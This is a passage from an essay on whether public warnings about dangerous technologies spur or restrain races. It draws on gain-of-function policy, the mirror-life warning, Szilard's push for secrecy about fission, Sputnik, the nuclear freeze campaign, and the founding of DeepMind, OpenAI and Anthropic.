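The 2013 framework can be partly credited to the public argument. It appeared 17 months after the Malta conference, and Epstein describes it as the basis for all the later American rules on enhanced pandemic viruses. One condition was that the virus could plausibly arise in nature, which ruled out creating a disease that would threaten people only if it escaped from the laboratory studying it.

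In practice, the health department reviewed only four projects in the seven years after the 2017 framework took effect. It approved two with changes, funded the less risky part of another, and rejected one. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institution did research that might create an enhanced pandemic pathogen. Some may have misunderstood the definition, and several may have worked at the same institution. Unless those problems explain the gap, most of this research was escaping review.

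The July 2026 policy is much stricter. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) says it replaces the earlier rules and covers any biological agent rather than a fixed list. Borderline projects can still receive money after an independent review, but institutions that break the rules may lose federal funding for up to five years. Wain-Hobson (2026) says in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that the ban covers experiments like those of Fouchier and Kawaoka. American policy took almost 15 years to move from debate over publishing such work to a ban on funding it.

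Some supporters of tighter control are unhappy with the result. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, as saying that the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict. The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall thinks it is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. Forty projects that the government suspended in 2025 remain on hold, and about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Public alarm can produce a rule that stops useful work as well as dangerous work. The ban applies only to federally funded research, although institutions that receive federal money must also monitor some research that the government doesn't fund.

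### Deciding what to disclose

Lewis and colleagues propose that scientists consider the hazards before starting an experiment, because by the time a paper is ready there may be no good options left. Scientists should then ask how much the results would help people with good and bad intentions, compared with what is already available. If they disclose anything, they should do so in the way that gives defenders the greatest advantage over attackers.

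The comparison with what is already available matters because most dangerous projects need several pieces of knowledge, and one piece is less useful to an attacker who lacks the others. The hardest piece to discover is usually the most hazardous, and it may be a practical skill that no paper describes. A fact that is useless today may also become dangerous when the necessary equipment gets cheap. Lewis and colleagues think uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating a catastrophe does more harm than overestimating one.

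Lewis and colleagues don't conclude that silence is always the cautious choice. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mouse numbers reported that a modified mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so some experts thought the paper should never have been published. Others thought it was useful because it showed that vaccines alone might not be enough against smallpox, which encouraged work on drugs. Lewis and colleagues judge that disclosure needs an especially good reason in a case like this, where the worst outcome threatens civilisation.

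In 2013, scientists withheld the genetic sequence of what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin because no known antitoxin appeared to work against it. The secrecy also limited how many groups could look for a treatment and delayed other laboratories in checking the findings. When those laboratories eventually received samples, their tests contradicted the claims that the toxin was new and that it resisted known antitoxins.

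The same thing can happen with AI. If a company says a model is too dangerous to describe, outsiders can't tell whether it is reporting a threat or advertising a product. Lewis and colleagues favour arrangements between full openness and full secrecy, such as checking who gets access to sensitive information. An AI company could let independent testers examine a dangerous capability and publish only their conclusion. That would give the public a reason to believe the warning without telling competitors how the company achieved the result.

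Scientists can also limit how far they go to prove a danger. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* advises people who find a gap in the screening of synthetic DNA to take as few steps as possible towards a real biological hazard, and not to make something harmful just to show that they can. A campaigner who wants a dramatic demonstration of dangerous AI faces the same choice about how far to go, because the demonstration may persuade legislators but also proves to engineers that such AI can be built.

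These rules work better for specific results than for a public campaign. A scientist can redact a method or send it only to trusted colleagues, but campaigners have to spread their central claim widely, so they can only choose which claims to make and how much to say about them.

### The warning about mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right glove. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from one form and its DNA from one form. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota and 37 other scientists warned in the *Science* paper *Confronting risks of mirror life* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium. The viruses and other natural enemies that limit ordinary bacteria might not affect it either. If it escaped, it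 could infect people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

Nobody had made a mirror bacterium, and the group thought the first was at least a decade away. It recommended that nobody try to make one unless strong evidence emerged that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and that funders refuse to support attempts. Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell but abandoned the goal after studying the risks.

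Publishing the warning about mirror life created an idea hazard, because it told everyone that an organism might exist against which nature has almost no defence. But it could not reveal a working method, because there wasn't one. The few people who might soon be able to build such an organism were also sophisticated enough to work out the danger for themselves, which is a reason to share the information, by the reasoning of Lewis and colleagues.

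A private warning might have reached everyone already working on mirror cells, but it would have missed a chemist who entered the field five years later and set out to make a mirror cell for harmless reasons. Lewis and colleagues observe that keeping people uninformed makes such accidents more likely. Adamala's group wanted a discussion that included funders, governments and the public, and it published a technical report of about 300 pages so that other scientists could check its reasoning.

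The harm may come later. If building artificial cells becomes cheap, many more people will be able to act on an idea that nobody can withdraw. The hazard rule about falling costs therefore leads to the opposite conclusion from the rule about sophisticated misusers. Publishing early still seems right to methodical planners, who need years to agree on controls, but only if governments use that time.

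Wain-Hobson notes that a footnote in the July 2026 policy, issued 19 months after the warning, adds creating mirror organisms to the research that the US government will not fund. Many of the *Science* authors wanted this, though the policy grew out of a wider campaign against risky virus research and might have appeared without them. Huxiu reported in September 2026 that no government had passed a law against mirror life and that scientists disagreed about whether to ban it at this stage.

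A broad ban could do some harm. Chemists make individual mirror-image molecules that could be good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and Adamala's group did not want to stop that work. The line between a molecule and a living, reproducing cell is fairly clear, so a rule can forbid making mirror cells while protecting most of the benefits.

### Few builders and little profit

Mirror life shows that telling people about an extreme danger needn't start a race to create it. Some of the scientists best placed to build a mirror organism were persuaded of the danger and argued publicly against building one. But they had much less to lose by holding back than AI companies do.

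RAND's race game, in which each side chooses between a normal and an accelerated pace, helps to show the difference. When coming first was worth 8 more than coming second, both sides would choose the normal pace only if they rated the harm from the danger above 2. If coming first is worth 0.4 more, a rating above 0.1 is enough. The first team to make a mirror bacterium might win a prize and prestige, but it would have no obvious product to sell and no reason to expect power over its rivals, so a modest fear of disaster could outweigh the reward.

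Partial success is also worth much more in AI. Companies can sell each improved model on the way to superintelligence, and armies can use it. Research on mirror molecules has useful stopping points too, but they lie on the safe side of a visible boundary. No comparable boundary separates a very useful AI system from one its makers can't control.

AI is also funded differently from academic biology. Academic biologists depend heavily on grants, so a few public and charitable funders can make a project very difficult by refusing to support it. AI companies get money from customers and private investors, so a funding rule like the one the United States adopted in July 2026 would barely slow them. People with a great deal of money at stake would oppose a law that slowed them more.

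The mirror life warning also came before anyone had a programme to defend. Governments and companies already have large AI programmes, and the heads of some of those companies have warned about extinction while continuing to build. So Adamala's decision to stop is encouraging evidence about scientists who can easily change direction, but much weaker evidence about a company that expects a rival to take its place.

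The wording of the warnings may matter too. Al-Zawahiri heard that biological weapons were devastating and easy to make. Readers of the mirror life article learned that a mirror organism would be hard to make and could harm everyone, including its maker, which gives an ambitious government little reason to want one. AI campaigners can emphasize shared danger too, but they can't expect the same response, because al-Qaeda and a group of academic biologists would probably have reacted differently to any warning.

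## Case histories from nuclear weapons and the space race

Governments seldom say at the time why they start a weapons programme. Historians have since read many of the letters, diaries and committee papers on the atomic bomb and the Cold War, so they can sometimes tell who heard a warning and what that person did next. Some of these warnings were private letters, and others reached tens of millions of people. A few physicists tried to keep the danger secret.

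### Szilard's plan for secrecy

In January 1939, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in New York, learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it, a process called fission. If each split released more than one new neutron, the splitting could spread in a chain reaction and perhaps cause an enormous explosion. Szilard had feared something like this for five years. He wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to keep Germany from learning whether fission released these extra neutrons.

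*Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) uses letters, cables and interviews to reconstruct what followed. Szilard first approached Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who replied "Nuts!" Each man thought his own approach was the cautious one. Fermi wanted to play down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard wanted to assume it would happen and take precautions.

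On 2 February, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was working on the same question, to say that he might later send a cable asking for secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and Fermi wrote without mentioning secrecy. The French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

They had not yet published the crucial number, how many neutrons each split releases. At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them until it was safe. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would share manuscripts. Fermi had reluctantly agreed to hold back Columbia's papers, a group in Washington promised to cooperate, and two leading British physicists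 offered support.

Joliot-Curie refused, partly because he believed in open science. His group also needed credit for its discoveries to raise money for nuclear power, which looked much closer than a bomb. The French doubted that two refugees in New York could get every laboratory to honor an unprecedented pact, and they expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany anyway. A press agency had also wrongly told American newspapers that the Washington group had already made the French discovery, so it no longer seemed to be a secret.

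On 22 April, the French published their estimate of three to four neutrons per split. In Britain, the physicist George Thomson decided to warn his government, and in Germany, scientists wrote independently to the education ministry and the War Office. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which summarises a study of Szilard done for the institute, likewise traces several countries' weapons programmes to Joliot-Curie's decision to publish.

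The true figure is about 2.5. Columbia's estimate of about two made a chain reaction look barely possible. The French paper may therefore have alarmed governments partly because its figure was too high.

In early 1939, according to Weart, only the Columbia group was doing an experiment like the French one, so a pact between the two might have caused a real delay. But the historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment under his essay *A bomb without Einstein?* (2014), quotes the physicist Ernest Lawrence's postwar view that if Germany had concealed the discovery of fission, Americans would have discovered it themselves within a few weeks.

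Szilard had more success in 1940. He withheld his own paper on how a reactor might work and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back one about a new element that reactors could produce. Turner predicted that this element, later named plutonium, would also undergo fission. That June, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step in producing it without seeing the connection to fission. Their paper drew protests from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on the subject, without help from the government.

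Both plans protected scientists' claims to have made a discovery first, so other differences must help explain why Breit's succeeded. By June 1940, German troops were overrunning France. Breit wrote as a member of a National Research Council committee, while Szilard had written as a refugee. Breit also needed agreement in only one country, whereas Szilard's 1939 plan could be ended by a single refusal from any laboratory in four countries.

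### The graphite result

The most famous success of this secrecy concerns graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Two candidates were graphite, which was convenient, and heavy water, which was very scarce. In spring 1940, Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, found that graphite absorbs very few neutrons. Szilard asked them not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior colleague, sided with Szilard.

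In January 1941, Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured the absorption of German graphite and concluded that carbon would not work. *Piles of piles* (2020) repeats the traditional account that Bothe's error made Germany depend on Norwegian heavy water, whose supply Allied bombers and commandos kept disrupting. Weart thought that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the Second World War.

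Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute this. They recalculated the wartime measurements using modern data. Absorption is in millibarns, a unit for how likely a nucleus is to capture a neutron, and the last column expresses all the impurities as the amount of boron that would have the same effect:

| Material | Neutron absorption (millibarns) | Impurities (parts per million of boron) |
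|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite, Germany | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| Early National Carbon graphite, US | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Speer graphite, US | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Later National Carbon graphite, US | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | 3.2 | 0 |

A German physicist had calculated that a reactor could not work if the moderator's absorption was above 7.8. Siemens graphite was just below that limit, so a reactor made from it would have been impractically large. American graphite was purer mainly because it was made from an unusually clean petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. Germany had stopped receiving American coke in January 1940 and badly needed its own for making steel. By February 1942, the German army knew that boron had contaminated Bothe's sample, but it judged purer carbon practically impossible to make.

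Fermi's secret figure might still have helped Bothe. Werner Heisenberg had predicted an absorption of 3 millibarns for pure carbon, and Bothe took his own high measurement as evidence that Heisenberg was wrong. Fermi also got 3, though Park and colleagues think his value was that low because of errors in his experiment. If Bothe had seen an American measurement that agreed with Heisenberg, he would have had good reason to suspect impurities earlier, though this would not have given Germany cleaner coke. MIRI also concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German programme on average, but may have made little difference because the programme was so far behind for other reasons.

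The silence also affected friendly countries. French physicists who had escaped to Britain also favoured heavy water, and the British followed them in thinking carbon an unlikely choice.

### Flerov and the missing articles

Secrecy can itself alert a rival. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously, was serving in the Red Army in 1942 when he got hold of recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared and concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb. He wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to build one.

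Igor Golovin, a colleague of the Soviet programme's leader, Igor Kurchatov, had a similar recollection, according to the bookseller's blog JF Ptak Science Books. He said that the lack of any American response to the discovery by Flerov and his co-author helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing the bomb. This account is third-hand, but it fits Bostrom's warning that suppressing an idea can backfire.

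The Kremlin had other sources besides Flerov's letter, which was probably not the most important. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb geographies* that Soviet intelligence reported large British and American efforts soon after Germany invaded in June 1941, and that the reports drew the Kremlin's interest. Scientific Russia says that Flerov returned from the front in 1943 because intelligence had confirmed the Western work. His inference may have helped Soviet physicists make their case to leaders who already had spies' reports.

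Breit's committee kept the details of American research out of the journals, but readers could still see that something important was going on. Flerov could notice the gap in publications because physicists had published so freely before. AI companies that have published their research for years would create a similar gap if they all stopped at once.

### The letter to Roosevelt

While trying to keep fission secret from Germany, Szilard also wanted the American government to take it seriously. He and Albert Einstein prepared a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939. It told Roosevelt that uranium might soon become an important source of energy and alerted him to the possibility of a bomb (Einstein 1939). According to the Nuclear Museum, the letter was largely a result of Szilard's fear that Germany would build one.

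The letter reached Roosevelt in mid-October, and he set up an advisory committee on uranium. In November the committee recommended buying uranium oxide and paying for more experiments, according to the Library of Congress (2020). But Weart describes the committee as all but inactive in the spring of 1940, and Wellerstein writes that by early 1941 it had concluded that atomic bombs were possible in theory but unlikely to appear soon.

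The push to build a bomb came from Britain. In early 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, worked out that it was possible to separate enough of a rare form of uranium to make one. Their memorandum was the first technical description of nuclear weapons to reach senior officials in Britain or the United States, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (2025). A British government committee, code-named MAUD, then concluded that a bomb would be much easier to build than the Americans thought, and sent the physicist Mark Oliphant to make sure they understood. In late 1941 he persuaded Vannevar Bush, a powerful American science administrator. Bush and other scientists took the work away from the uranium committee, and by late 1942 it had become the Manhattan Project.

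Wellerstein doubts that the outcome would have been very different without Einstein's letter, and Roosevelt had already heard of fission before he received it. The Nuclear Museum calls the letter "vital", but Wellerstein's argument is more convincing, because two years passed between the letter and the serious effort, and by then new people with new information had taken over. He adds that after the war the US government encouraged the legend of the letter's importance by inserting copies into the official report on the bomb. The implication was that others could hardly object to work that a famous pacifist had thought necessary.

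Einstein's general warning led to a committee and some reports, while a calculation that a bomb was feasible led to a weapons programme. Critics of awareness campaigns may therefore have more reason to worry about an engineer who tells a ministry what it would take to build an AI system than about a celebrity who says AI is dangerous.

Szilard's fear of Germany proved exaggerated. German scientists worked on fission, but the Nuclear Museum says that they never came remotely close to a bomb. By 1945 Szilard feared the use of an American bomb instead, and drafted a petition for the project's scientists to sign. The Library of Congress says that he and Einstein came to regret their work. But neither man could have known in 1939 that the German programme would fail, and waiting for proof would have been very risky if it had succeeded.

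### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The launch shows how a public can respond when it learns that a rival has a powerful new capability, although it was not a warning campaign.

Americans did not panic at once. In *The Real Sputnik Story*, Begley recalls that a *Newsweek* reporter in Boston found "massive" indifference that weekend, and that the Soviets had announced plans to go into space at least 20 times since 1951. According to NASA, the American space agency, the furore took several days to build, while opinion-makers worked out what the satellite meant for national security. On 9 October, President Dwight Eisenhower told reporters that it posed no additional threat. Many people disagreed, because a rocket that could put a satellite in orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to an American city. In November the Soviets launched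 a second satellite, which weighed about 1,000 pounds and carried a dog.

Even then, reactions were mixed. *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears* describes people who defended Eisenhower in newspapers and magazines or criticised those who spoke of a crisis.

Eisenhower was much less worried about Sputnik than the public, but he still changed many defence programmes to satisfy it. He admitted privately that at least two-thirds of one request for extra spending was meant to calm public fears rather than meet security needs. According to American Heritage, both Eisenhower and his predecessor had failed to see the full potential of satellites, but after Sputnik the public insisted on an energetic space programme. NASA opened on 1 October 1958.

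The alarm also fed the myth of a "missile gap". According to the think tank CSIS, Americans came to believe that the Soviets had more long-range missiles because of lingering fears from Sputnik, an exaggerated report in Congress, and the ambitions of Democratic candidates. The United States was actually ahead until the end of the 1960s. Eisenhower had information that would have reassured the public, but it was secret. CSIS thinks the episode is a lesson about secrecy as much as fear.

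Sputnik best supports the fear, among these cases, that public alarm will feed a race. The public pushed President Eisenhower into spending that he thought largely unnecessary, and politicians used the fear to demand more weapons. But Americans were reacting to a rival's success, not to a warning that satellites or missiles threatened both countries. A campaigner who says that China is about to overtake the United States in AI would come much closer to repeating the alarm of 1957 than one who says that nobody can control superintelligence.

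### The nuclear freeze

In December 1979, Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Peace groups had been asking the United States to stop alone. Forsberg told them that most Americans would support a call for both countries to stop.

*The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, by the historian Lawrence Wittner, describes the large campaign that followed. In March 1982, 159 of 180 town meetings in Vermont backed a freeze. On 12 June, close to a million people marched in New York, though the Arms Control Association's *Freeze!* puts the crowd at about 750,000. That autumn, voters approved a freeze in nine of the ten states where it was on the ballot. Five polls in 1983 found average support of 72%, with 20% opposed.

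Most supporters of a nuclear freeze backed it despite distrusting the Soviet Union. Overpeck (2012), in *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’*, cites polls from 1982 in which as many as eight in ten people favoured a freeze, and just as many suspected that the Soviet Union would break one.

President Ronald Reagan's administration saw the nuclear freeze movement as a threat to its plans for new nuclear weapons. It set up a group from several departments to campaign against the freeze, and Reagan said foreign agents had helped instigate the movement. The FBI found no evidence that the Soviets directed or manipulated it.

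The freeze movement did not achieve a freeze. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected one. Democrats adopted the idea in 1984, but Reagan easily won reelection and never negotiated a freeze. If the movement reduced the danger, it did so indirectly, by changing what leaders said or when they were willing to negotiate.

### What *The Day After* changed

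On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about the effects of nuclear war on people in Kansas and Missouri. The Department of Defense had offered to help with the production only if the script blamed the Soviet Union for the war. The film-makers refused because they wanted to show what nuclear war would do to ordinary people, whoever began it.

Nuclear freeze groups and conservatives both expected the film *The Day After* to change minds. Freeze groups organised viewing parties, while conservatives feared mass hysteria. In a memo headed *The Day After*, the White House aide Kevin Hopkins (1983) wrote that the film "could have a significant effect on public opinion".

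Researchers found little sign of that effect on people's policy views. In *Before and after the day after* (1986), Crossen, Smith and colleagues report on national telephone surveys they ran on the evening of the broadcast, before and after it aired. Views on nuclear war and defence changed little, but the film produced a "rally-round-the-flag" effect that helped Reagan. Overpeck cites another poll in which support for the freeze stayed the same.

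Most people already favoured a freeze, so support had little room to rise in these surveys. The surveys also captured only what viewers thought that night. *Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. It found that nuclear war became more salient to people and that they were more likely to intend to campaign against it. But they also felt less able to make a difference and expected less chance of surviving a war.

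Many of these changes also appeared in people who hadn't watched the film, so Schofield and Pavelchak also credit the publicity around it. This makes the cause harder to identify, because other Cold War news during those weeks could have affected everyone too.

As with AI regulation, a dramatic warning may do more to make people care about an issue than to change their view of it. It is a problem for campaigners that people became less confident they could make a difference, because campaigners need the people they frighten to believe political action can work.

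### Why Reagan changed course

Reagan began his presidency with a large nuclear build-up and ended it by signing treaties with the Soviet Union. Historians disagree about how much public alarm contributed to this change.

Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After* more than a month before it aired. In his diary for 10 October 1983, which Gizmodo quotes, he wrote that it left him "greatly depressed". Popular accounts often omit the rest of the entry, which Mental Floss includes, where he wrote that the United States must do everything it could "to have a deterrent" and prevent a nuclear war.

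Overpeck finds that *The Day After* had no immediate effect on Reagan's foreign policy. Reagan still insisted on putting new missiles in Europe. He also sped up research on the Strategic Defense Initiative, his planned missile shield, after realising that some officers on both sides thought a nuclear war winnable. A historian in the Open University's *The Day After 40 years on* agrees that Reagan became more conciliatory from that autumn, but thinks the film reflected the mood of the time more than it changed him.

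There is better evidence that the freeze movement influenced Reagan than that the film did. In April 1982, a month after senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying in public that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Wittner also quotes a remark Reagan made to his secretary of state, George Shultz, in the autumn of 1983. Reagan said that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should go to the Soviet leader and propose getting rid of all nuclear weapons. This is good evidence that he was thinking about political pressure, though it doesn't show that he would have acted differently without it.

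In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their land-based intermediate-range missiles, though the movement had asked for a freeze. Griffith (2025), reviewing Stephanie Freeman's *Dreams for a Decade*, points out that Reagan had wanted to eliminate them all along. His government stationed hundreds of new missiles in Western Europe and then gave them up in exchange for the elimination of the Soviet ones. An early freeze would have left it without those missiles to bargain with. Griffith thinks Freeman exaggerates what activists achieved.

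Another explanation is that the Soviet Union changed, since Reagan found a willing partner only after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985. But activists may have helped shape Gorbachev's views. He said that his thinking had absorbed the demands of antiwar groups, doctors and scientists, and he often met leaders of the Western peace movement. Freeman argues in *Dreams for a Decade* that campaigners and leaders together moved the two governments from limiting nuclear weapons to reducing them. Gorbachev's praise for activists is only moderate evidence of their influence, because he had an obvious interest in flattering Western critics of American policy.

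Accounts from both sides may be biased. Peterson (2011) observes in *Peace through strength* that historians of Reagan tend to play down the freeze, while former members of the movement have written much of its history. The evidence suggests that protest changed what Reagan said and made talks more politically attractive to him, but that his own aims shaped the treaty and Gorbachev made it possible.

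### An enemy or a shared danger

Szilard's fear of Germany and the alarm over Sputnik both concerned an enemy who might get ahead, so the natural response was to build faster. The freeze campaign instead told Americans that both countries' weapons endangered them. Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012) credits the campaign's success to a simple promise that both sides would stop together. In RAND's race game, restraint also depends on both sides choosing it.

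But describing a danger as shared doesn't determine how listeners respond to it. *The Day After* blamed nobody for the war, yet Reagan took it as a reason for a strong deterrent and a missile shield. He already believed these would prevent a war, and the film made preventing one seem more urgent. Developers who trust themselves more than their rivals respond similarly in Tan's race model.

Fear leads to restraint more easily when rivals can check that an agreement is being kept. The 1987 treaty let each country send inspectors to confirm that the other had destroyed its missiles. Most Americans suspected the Soviets of cheating, so an agreement based on trust alone would have been much harder to defend. In 1939, Joliot-Curie had no way to check whether other laboratories were holding back their results, and no promise from Germany would have satisfied Szilard. Inspectors could probably find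 and count the large computing centres needed to train the strongest AI models, but they would have more trouble telling what the computers were doing.

The United States and the Soviet Union also had less to gain from going faster when they negotiated in the 1980s. Each could already destroy the other, so a few hundred more missiles would not have brought victory. In 1939 nobody had an atomic bomb, and the first country to build one could expect an enormous advantage. Governments considering superintelligence are closer to that position, because nobody has built it and some officials expect it to be decisive. To agree to a freeze on AI, they would have to give up the chance of an advantage that more missiles could not have given Reagan or Gorbachev.

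## Testimony and documents from the founders of AI companies

In the 2000s, people who feared advanced AI faced much the same choice as Szilard in 1939. They could warn others, or prepare quietly and hope that nobody with money took an interest. Human-level AI was then a fringe idea, so silence might have kept it obscure for longer.

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, said in a 2011 interview that awareness of the risk was too low, but that greater awareness could be a "double edged sword". He said that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

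Some critics of awareness campaigns go further and argue that early warnings recruited the people who built advanced AI. Several of them have described their motives in interviews and private emails, and in 2026 some testified in court. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and later left, had sued it for abandoning its mission as a nonprofit. The trial produced useful testimony but did not settle why the founders started their companies. According to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026), the judge told both sides not to discuss AI's dangers to humanity. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jury rejected Musk's claims in May because he had sued too late, and did not rule on their merits.

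### DeepMind

DeepMind got its first money partly through people who were warning about AI. In 2010, Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit. The conference was run by the institute of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to take superintelligence seriously. It is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* says Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. That funder, the technology investor Peter Thiel, also gave Yudkowsky's institute early funding, according to the New Statesman (2025).

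The founders already wanted to build general AI. In Patel's interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg traces his expectations to about 2001, when he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He was persuaded by its argument about capability, rather than risk: computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades, making algorithms that could use them very valuable. *Book review*, which discusses Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, reports that Hassabis saw himself as a pure scientist who wanted to surpass Newton and Einstein, and was never part of the "Singularity crowd". This may partly be how Hassabis likes to see himself, since Mallaby spoke to him for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*.

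Legg took the warnings seriously and saw the danger as a reason to prepare while building AI. In 2011 he called AI his number one risk for the century and said the chance of human extinction soon after human-level AI might be 5% or 50%. But he thought nobody could make AI safe without a concrete understanding of how it would work. In a blog post written before DeepMind existed, he proposed a parent organisation that would back several promising teams and make the leading design safe once it started to make serious progress.

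Musk also invested in DeepMind, and *Book review* suggests that he may have helped prompt Google to buy the company by boasting about it to Google co-founder Larry Page. Musk tried to buy DeepMind himself in early 2014, allegedly to safeguard it for humanity, but Hassabis chose Google, mainly because it could promise enough computing power. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that summer, so it can't be what first interested Musk in owning an AI company.

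### OpenAI

OpenAI looks like an example of the pattern Karnofsky described in Cold Takes, in which people hear about AI's dangers and decide to build it before the wrong people do. On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of emails released by the court and the company.

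Both men knew the warnings well. A reader's comment under *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman)* says that each had read *Superintelligence* and met Bostrom at least once in 2015. Altman also wrote a blog post that year about the danger of superintelligence. But he was interested in its benefits too, and according to the NonZero Newsletter, one of the main ones he gave was that people might upload their minds and "live forever in computers".

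To get from a warning about extinction to his conclusion, Altman also had to believe that somebody would build AI regardless and that his group would do it better than Google. These are the beliefs behind the "saviour premium" in Tan's race model.

For Musk, the second belief seems to have come from Page. Musk testified that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine so long as AI survived, then called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* quotes Musk as saying, "The reason OpenAI exists is that Larry Page called me a 'speciesist.'" According to Newsday, Altman testified that part of the founders' aim was to keep AGI out of any one person's control. In both accounts, a particular rival mattered at least as much as the general danger.

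The emails are better evidence than the testimony because Musk and Altman wrote them long before they were trying to win a lawsuit. But Altman was asking for help from Musk, who was rich and was telling "anyone and everyone" about AI safety, as Musk put it in Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Altman would have had good reason to stress safety even if he cared more about the technology.

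Altman also wanted to start building before asking for regulation. In June 2015 he advised Musk to hold back a planned letter about regulation until the laboratory that became OpenAI was under way. He expected more people to support the letter then, but the delay meant that OpenAI would already be competing when it called for limits on everyone.

Fear of AI in the wrong hands helped OpenAI hire. Musk wrote that "the whole point" of the launch announcement was to attract top talent, and the announcement promised AI that would benefit humanity as a whole. When DeepMind prepared large counteroffers, Altman told Musk that DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. The founding researchers accepted salaries that soon came to $275,000, plus a small stake in Y Combinator's companies. Facebook had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million a year. Money still mattered, since Altman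 raised everyone's pay by $100,000 the day after the launch and another candidate hesitated over the pay cut. But the mission probably let OpenAI hire people it couldn't otherwise have afforded.

A warning also affected how much OpenAI planned to publish. In January 2016, someone sent Musk an essay arguing that giving away AI research could help an unscrupulous person build unsafe AI. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". Planning to become less open was a sensible response to an information hazard, but it also suited a company that would later want to protect its secrets.

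Musk was already describing a race with DeepMind in February 2016, two months after OpenAI's launch. He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI needed the best people in the world or DeepMind would beat it.

DeepMind's founders felt betrayed. Hassabis had hoped to gather the best researchers in a single careful project. Mallaby writes that Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board, then used what they had heard about its plans to help set up a competitor. This appears to be Hassabis's side of the story. If it is accurate, people can reveal useful information to a future rival even at a private meeting about safety.

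### Anthropic and xAI

Seven former OpenAI leaders founded Anthropic in 2021. The company's stated reason for building AI resembles the one Altman gave in 2015. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, it describes its strategy as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers focused on safety should be at the frontier. Legg told Patel that he had known Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, since about 2005 and that they had talked on and off about AGI safety.

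Concern about AI played a larger part in the founding of Anthropic than of any other AI company, if Anthropic's own explanation is right. But its founders were already building AI at OpenAI, so the warnings didn't bring them into the field in 2021. The warnings gave them a reason to leave and start a competing company.

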